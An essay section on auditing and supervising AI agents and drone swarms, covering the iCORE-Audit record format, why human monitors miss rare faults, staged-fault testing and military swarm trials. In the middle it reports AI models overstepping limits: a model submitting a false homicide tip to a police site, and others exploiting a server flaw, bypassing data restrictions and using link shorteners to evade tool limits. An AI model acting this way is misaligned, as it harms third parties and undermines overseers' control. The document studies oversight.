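In *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose recording these connections during the work. Their format, iCORE, has three parts. The first records actions and their products, such as messages and test results. The second lists the work still to do, its status and the agent assigned to it. The third records which action changed which piece of work, and on what evidence.

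A program called iCORE-Audit checks each proposed change against these records. It does not mark work as done without valid evidence, and it reports when another agent is clearly better suited to a task. Before requesting a repair, it locks the list of affected work so that agents can't improve their score by dropping the difficult parts. The responsible agent then proposes a repair, which the program also checks.

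The researchers prove that if the initial records are justified and every later change follows the rules, an auditor can trace every claim in the records to evidence. If the system also records every change and its effects, the auditor can reconstruct each earlier state, apart from details declared unimportant in advance. But a justified claim can still be wrong. The proof that final decisions are correct requires checks that can detect every relevant fault, which few real projects have.

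A further result links the quality score q, which runs from 0 to 1, to how well the team performs on average:

expected performance ≥ 2 × (p − ε) × (q − 0.5), for q above 0.5.

Here p is the minimum value that a suitable agent must offer on every piece of work, and ε is the largest advantage another agent may have before the program recommends reassignment. With the values used in the experiments, p = 0.65 and ε = 0.05, a quality score of 0.85 guarantees an expected performance of at least 0.42. This guarantee holds only if the checks are adequate, total performance is a weighted sum over separate pieces of work, and the estimates of what each agent can contribute are not too optimistic.

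In tests with three agents running a very small language model, final performance averaged 0.667 with iCORE-Audit. It averaged 0.356 when agents could see the same records but received no diagnoses or requests for repair. The best of the simpler systems scored 0.495, so access to better records alone did not help these teams. The tasks were highly structured, and the model chose from a limited set of options.

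The method suits work that divides into named pieces. It could cover the wildfire group's planning software, where a recent image is the evidence for a claim such as "area 12 mapped". It is of little use for the 300 choices a second made below the planning level, because no single change of heading completes a piece of work.

### A false tip that took 81 days to report

A complete record is of little use if nobody reviews it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model working alone, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not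 submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, nine days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until then, but afterwards found it in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic and the website had both held a record of the tip for more than two months, but nobody knew what it meant.

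The transcript did help once someone read it. The tip mentioned a person "matching the description", but the web page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company thinks the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though further analysis might change that view. The police could not have learned this from their copy of the form.

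Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip along with other cases, in which models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, the company ended the test that produced the tip and added a further check to future tests. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, US officials said on the day of the report that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents.

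A fire service should set deadlines for review and notification as well as for response. If the wildfire drones blocked a helicopter and nobody noticed for 81 days, the drones might fly dozens more missions under the same rules, and the helicopter's pilot might forget details that no log contains.

### The rate that seven companies kept private

Sometimes the records exist but outsiders can't see them. Senator Markey wrote to autonomous-vehicle companies asking how often their remote staff intervene. All seven that answered refused to disclose the rate, even after his office followed up.

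The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that without this figure the public can't judge how autonomous the vehicles are. It is particularly concerned about Tesla, whose remote staff may drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. The companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the car that passed the school bus in Austin had followed a remote worker's wrong answer. Outsiders can't tell how unusual that was without knowing how many answers remote workers give, how many are wrong, and how many of the wrong ones the vehicles reject.

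Staffing figures can't replace the missing rate of help requests. Suppose Waymo's roughly 70 remote workers were busy half the time and its 3,000 or so cars were all on the road. Each car would then request help about 0.7 times an hour if a request took a minute to handle, or 4.2 times an hour if it took ten seconds. Both rates are consistent with everything the company has published.

A car that drives cautiously may send more requests than one that drives recklessly, so a high rate would not prove that a car drives badly. To interpret the rate, a regulator would also need to know what prompted the requests and what happened after the answers. Companies may have commercial reasons not to publish all this, but they could show it to outside investigators in confidence. Anthropic agreed to something similar after its models attacked real systems. It gave METR, an organisation that evaluates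 AI models, access to transcripts from before, during and after the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

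## Testing whether the supervision works

Even if Waymo and the other companies published how often their remote staff intervene, outsiders wouldn't know how often the staff should have intervened. Suppose the supervisor of the invented wildfire group intervenes twice in 100 hours of flight. Perhaps two serious faults occurred and she dealt with both, or 20 occurred and she missed 18. In both cases, the log of her commands would look the same and the staff rota would show a trained person at the console throughout.

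Trained people can miss many problems even when looking straight at them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. Measuring how well a supervisor does requires knowing which faults she missed, and the surest way to know is to cause some faults on purpose.

### What to measure

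| Measure | How to calculate it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults noticed | Faults she noticed, divided by all serious faults | Leaving out faults that nobody reported |
| Time to a correct intervention | From the first detectable sign until the group is safe | Averaging only the successes |
| Wrong interventions | Needless or harmful commands per hour | Counting only those that did damage |
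| Harm avoided | Harm with nobody at the console, minus harm with her there | Comparing different situations |
| Performance at peak load | The same four measures in the busiest half hour | Averaging over the whole shift |

An intervention that comes too late to prevent harm should count as a failure, even if the command was sensible. The team should report the slowest intervention times as well as the average.

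The most important measure is harm avoided, which is the number of harms without a supervisor minus the number with one. Suppose engineers run 100 simulated faults twice, with the shields and monitors working both times. With nobody at the console, 40 faults end in harm and the software handles the other 60. In the second run, a supervisor prevents 28 of the 40 harms but causes three new ones among the 60. That leaves 15 harms, so she has avoided 25. The result can also be negative, as it was for one of the tunnel systems in Jiang and colleagues' study.

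Tests should report peak load separately from average load because the average can hide it. For the OFFSET commanders, the overall overload rate hid a busy half hour in which the rate was five times higher.

### Why people miss rare faults

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of these in the first half hour and more than 25% after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

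Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The paper also reports miss rates of 11%, 25% and 52% for common, rarer and very rare targets.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 people and found the same pattern. Misses rose from 10% to 19% to 31% as the share of displays with a tool fell from 50% to 10% to 2%. But half the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. They had apparently seen many of the tools and pressed "no" out of habit.

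The wildfire supervisor shouldn't rely on a button that replays the last ten seconds, though it would give her a similar second chance. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that a chance to correct answers did not remove the effect in harder searches. A supervisor who overlooks a fault usually presses nothing, so she has no hasty answer to correct.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the most complete review so far, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

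Feedback after every answer made people even more reluctant to report a target. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that nothing was there. A console that regularly showed the supervisor that she had been right to report nothing would probably make her worse at the job.

The effect also occurs among specialists in real work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which mammographers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common.

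Most of this research used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, which is frequent compared with the faults a supervisor looks for. If the invented group has one serious fault in ten hours and the supervisor checks her screen every ten seconds, she sees a new fault on about one check in 3,600, or 0.03%. Mitroff and Biggs studied similarly rare items in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

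These percentages don't transfer directly to a supervisor. Paavola and Moore (2025) point out in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* that standard experiments use still displays, whereas a lifeguard, for example, watches a moving scene continuously. A drone fault may also stay visible through several checks. The closest match is a simulation of multi-camera video surveillance, described in Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*. People missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and 25% when 25 appeared.

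Boredom may explain much of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) interrupted 60 people during a search to ask whether they were thinking about something else. Their minds wandered more when targets were rare, and in most analyses this accounted for most of the extra misses. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect, because much earlier work points to one. If they are right about mind wandering, giving supervisors something useful to do will help more than telling them to look harder.

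### Losing the skill to take over

A supervisor has to notice a fault and then take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation also erodes the skill needed to take over. An operator who runs a chemical plant by hand learns how it responds. Once software runs the plant, the operator only watches, and the skill fades. The operator then has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

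The first operators of an automated plant can draw on skills they learned before it was automated, but their successors never learned those skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most training for its operators, because they get the least practice.

The problem is worse for a learned group. Nobody has ever flown 60 drones by hand, so the wildfire supervisor has no earlier skill to fall back on, and each retraining of the policy can make what she has learned about the group outdated.

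Regular simulator practice with the current policy should help supervisors, since participants in Nagavalli and colleagues' study learned to time their commands to a scripted swarm. But as Bainbridge pointed out, a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

### Rotation and inserted test faults

Rotating supervisors is the simplest way to counter fading attention, and airports already do it. European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes data from working checkpoints in which the detection rate fell after ten minutes when workload was high. It fell by only 2% at first, then faster.

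Breaks did not improve detection in a more direct test. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners work through simulated bags for an hour, some with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and some without, and performance did not fall in either group. Both results may be right, since a busy checkpoint is more tiring than a simulation. Rotation also has a disadvantage specific to drone supervision, because each new supervisor needs time to learn what the group is doing. A fire service could stage faults at different points in a shift and use the results to set the shift length.

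Airports also insert test faults. Software adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test. Many countries require these tests, which measure each screener's performance and make weapons seem less rare.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such tests help people find real targets. Students searched displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T, and showed the students where it was, the students found more of the real ones with no increase in false alarms. In a version with two kinds of target and 32 people, the detection rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

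But the benefit did not spread to other targets. When people searched for both T and O and every test display contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in the later version suggested that this was because the tests drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the more frequent test letter. If the fire service inserted only failing motors, its supervisors would probably get better at noticing failing motors but not blocked corridors.

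Chen and Howe's results are less encouraging. They compared inserted tests with having two people check every image. The tests raised the share of displays with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people found more real targets but also reported more that weren't there, and Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial. Extra false alarms might be tolerable over the wildfire if the supervisor responds to each one by looking at the corridor for five seconds, but not if she sends the drones home.

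Inserting faults into a live drone display also carries a risk that baggage screening doesn't, because a supervisor who sees a fake blocked corridor may order real drones to descend. The software would have to hold back any command that responds to the test, end the test at once if a real alarm sounds, and insert no faults while a helicopter is near.

### How many staged faults are enough

Suppose the supervisor notices all 60 faults that the fire service stages. If her true miss rate is m and the faults are independent, the chance of a perfect score in n tests is

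(1 − m)ⁿ.

With a miss rate of 5%, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So a perfect score makes a miss rate above 5% unlikely but does not rule out one just below it. The highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves open at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Staged faults, none missed | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

A single miss makes the task longer. Showing a miss rate below 1% then takes 473 staged faults instead of 299.

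The total can also mislead if it mixes easy and hard faults. If only ten of the 60 faults are visible at group level, such as a closed corridor, her miss rate for those could still be 26%. To show a miss rate below 5% for each of five kinds of fault, the team needs 59 tests of each kind with no misses, or 295 altogether. If ten supervisors share 299 tests, each has faced only about 30, so a perfect result is much weaker evidence about any one of them than about the team.

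A harder problem is that staging enough faults changes what the test measures. At the hypothetical group's real rate of one serious fault in ten hours, 299 faults would take 2,990 hours, well over a year of full-time shifts. At six an hour, they would take about 50 hours, but faults would then be 60 times as common as in real flight, and people are much more likely to notice a fault when faults are common. The fire service could stage most faults at the high rate to test the display and the procedures, and hide a few in ordinary shifts to see how much worse supervisors do when they aren't expecting a fault.

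Staged faults may also look different from real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 test images from their airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners at the airport detected 88% of test images on average, but they may have caught some of these by noticing the fake instead of the weapon.

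Similarly, operators may be able to tell that a drone fault is staged because it starts too suddenly, or happens on a calm day when nothing else is going wrong. The people who stage faults are also limited to those they have imagined. Replaying real faults from the flight logs would help, as would having someone other than the display's designers invent the rest.

### From the simulator to 60 drones

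The fire service's test programme might have these invented stages:

| Stage | Group | What the team tests | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, nobody at the console | 60 simulated drones | Thousands of flights with random faults | Automatic limits hold, and engineers know the window for each fault |
| Simulator with trained supervisors | 60 simulated drones | 59 staged faults of each kind, some at peak load | No misses |
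| Test range | 6 real drones, then 20 | Lost links, and a mock corridor that closes | Real settling times match the simulator |
| Fires with no crewed aircraft nearby | 20, then 40 | Ordinary flights with a few hidden test faults | 200 hours without a missed serious fault |
| Full service | 60 | Hidden test faults from time to time | None |

The 200-hour condition is weaker than it looks, because only about 20 serious faults would occur in that time. Even if the supervisor noticed all of them, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. The condition also depends on someone searching the logs for faults that the supervisor never reported.

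The simulated faults should include failures that share a cause. The San Francisco blackout darkened the traffic lights and, by one account, also cut cars off from their base, so testing either failure alone would have missed the combination. In the hypothetical drone case, a fire might blind 30 cameras with smoke and also burn through the power line to a radio mast. The supervisor can't command drones that have lost their link, so the test should check whether their fallback states work, whether she realises which drones no longer receive her commands, and what she does when they reconnect.

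Some staged faults should be visible only at group level, such as five drones blocking a mock corridor on the test range. The display already has a panel for the corridor, so the team should also stage an effect that has no panel, such as drones crowding the only safe landing site. Passing with 20 drones doesn't show that the supervision works with 60, because Mahran and colleagues' quadcopters settled differently in larger swarms.

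The service should write down beforehand which events will send it back a stage. Sensible triggers include a missed serious fault, a wrong intervention that causes harm, or a group measure outside the range seen in testing. Going back might mean using fewer drones, adding a second supervisor, or requiring prior approval for moves the original supervisor could previously only veto. The triggers should apply automatically, because during a fire season there will always be a good reason to carry on.

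The team also has to test the group in simulation again after each policy update. Engineers can rerun the first stage overnight and compare the new policy's settling times and group measures with the old one's. Some results from tests with supervisors still hold, such as how well a supervisor spots a frozen display, because they don't depend on how the drones fly. The team does have to restage faults in which the group misbehaves, since a change in how the drones fly can affect whether she recognises them.

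### The British Army's swarm trials

The British Army has been expanding its drone trials in similar steps. The drones coordinate and use learned software to recognise targets, but public accounts don't establish whether learned software also controls their movement.

In 2025, a single operator controlled three uncrewed air and land vehicles, and the UK government named drone swarms as the next stage. Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory, then had two groups of companies demonstrate swarms in realistic conditions. By September 2026, the army had completed eight weeks of experiments with eight aircraft and was planning more trials for 2026 to 2027. The test bed combines detailed simulation with live flights, according to Defense Advancement's *Applied Intuition UK to Lead Dstl Consortium for Advanced Drone Swarm Development*.

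izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*, which relays a report in The Telegraph, says that the company Applied Intuition made more than 200 test flights. In a trial in Wales, eight quadcopters tracked a mock armoured column, and a human operator gave permission before they carried out a simulated strike. The operator was therefore in the loop for the strike, whatever the arrangement for the flying.

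British, American and Australian soldiers also flew drone swarms over Salisbury Plain for the Army Warfighting Experiment 2026. They launched up to six drones at a time, up from two in earlier exercises, during three weeks of almost constant rain. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) says the experiment ended with assessed missions that tested "operator effectiveness and technical limits". UK Defence Journal's *Allies test drone swarm warfare at UK experiment* (2026) reports that participants identified clear rules for operating swarms as a central requirement, and that later experiments will combine live and virtual swarms.

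The sizes, durations and general aims of these trials are public. The accounts include no scores from the assessed missions, and no figures for faults missed, time to intervene, wrong interventions or performance at peak load. There may be good military reasons to keep this information private, but without the scores and figures, outsiders cannot judge whether an operator could supervise six or eight drones.

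The soldiers also retrained the target-recognition models during the experiment, so if the assessors had measured in the first week how well operators caught wrong identifications, they would have had to measure it again in the third.
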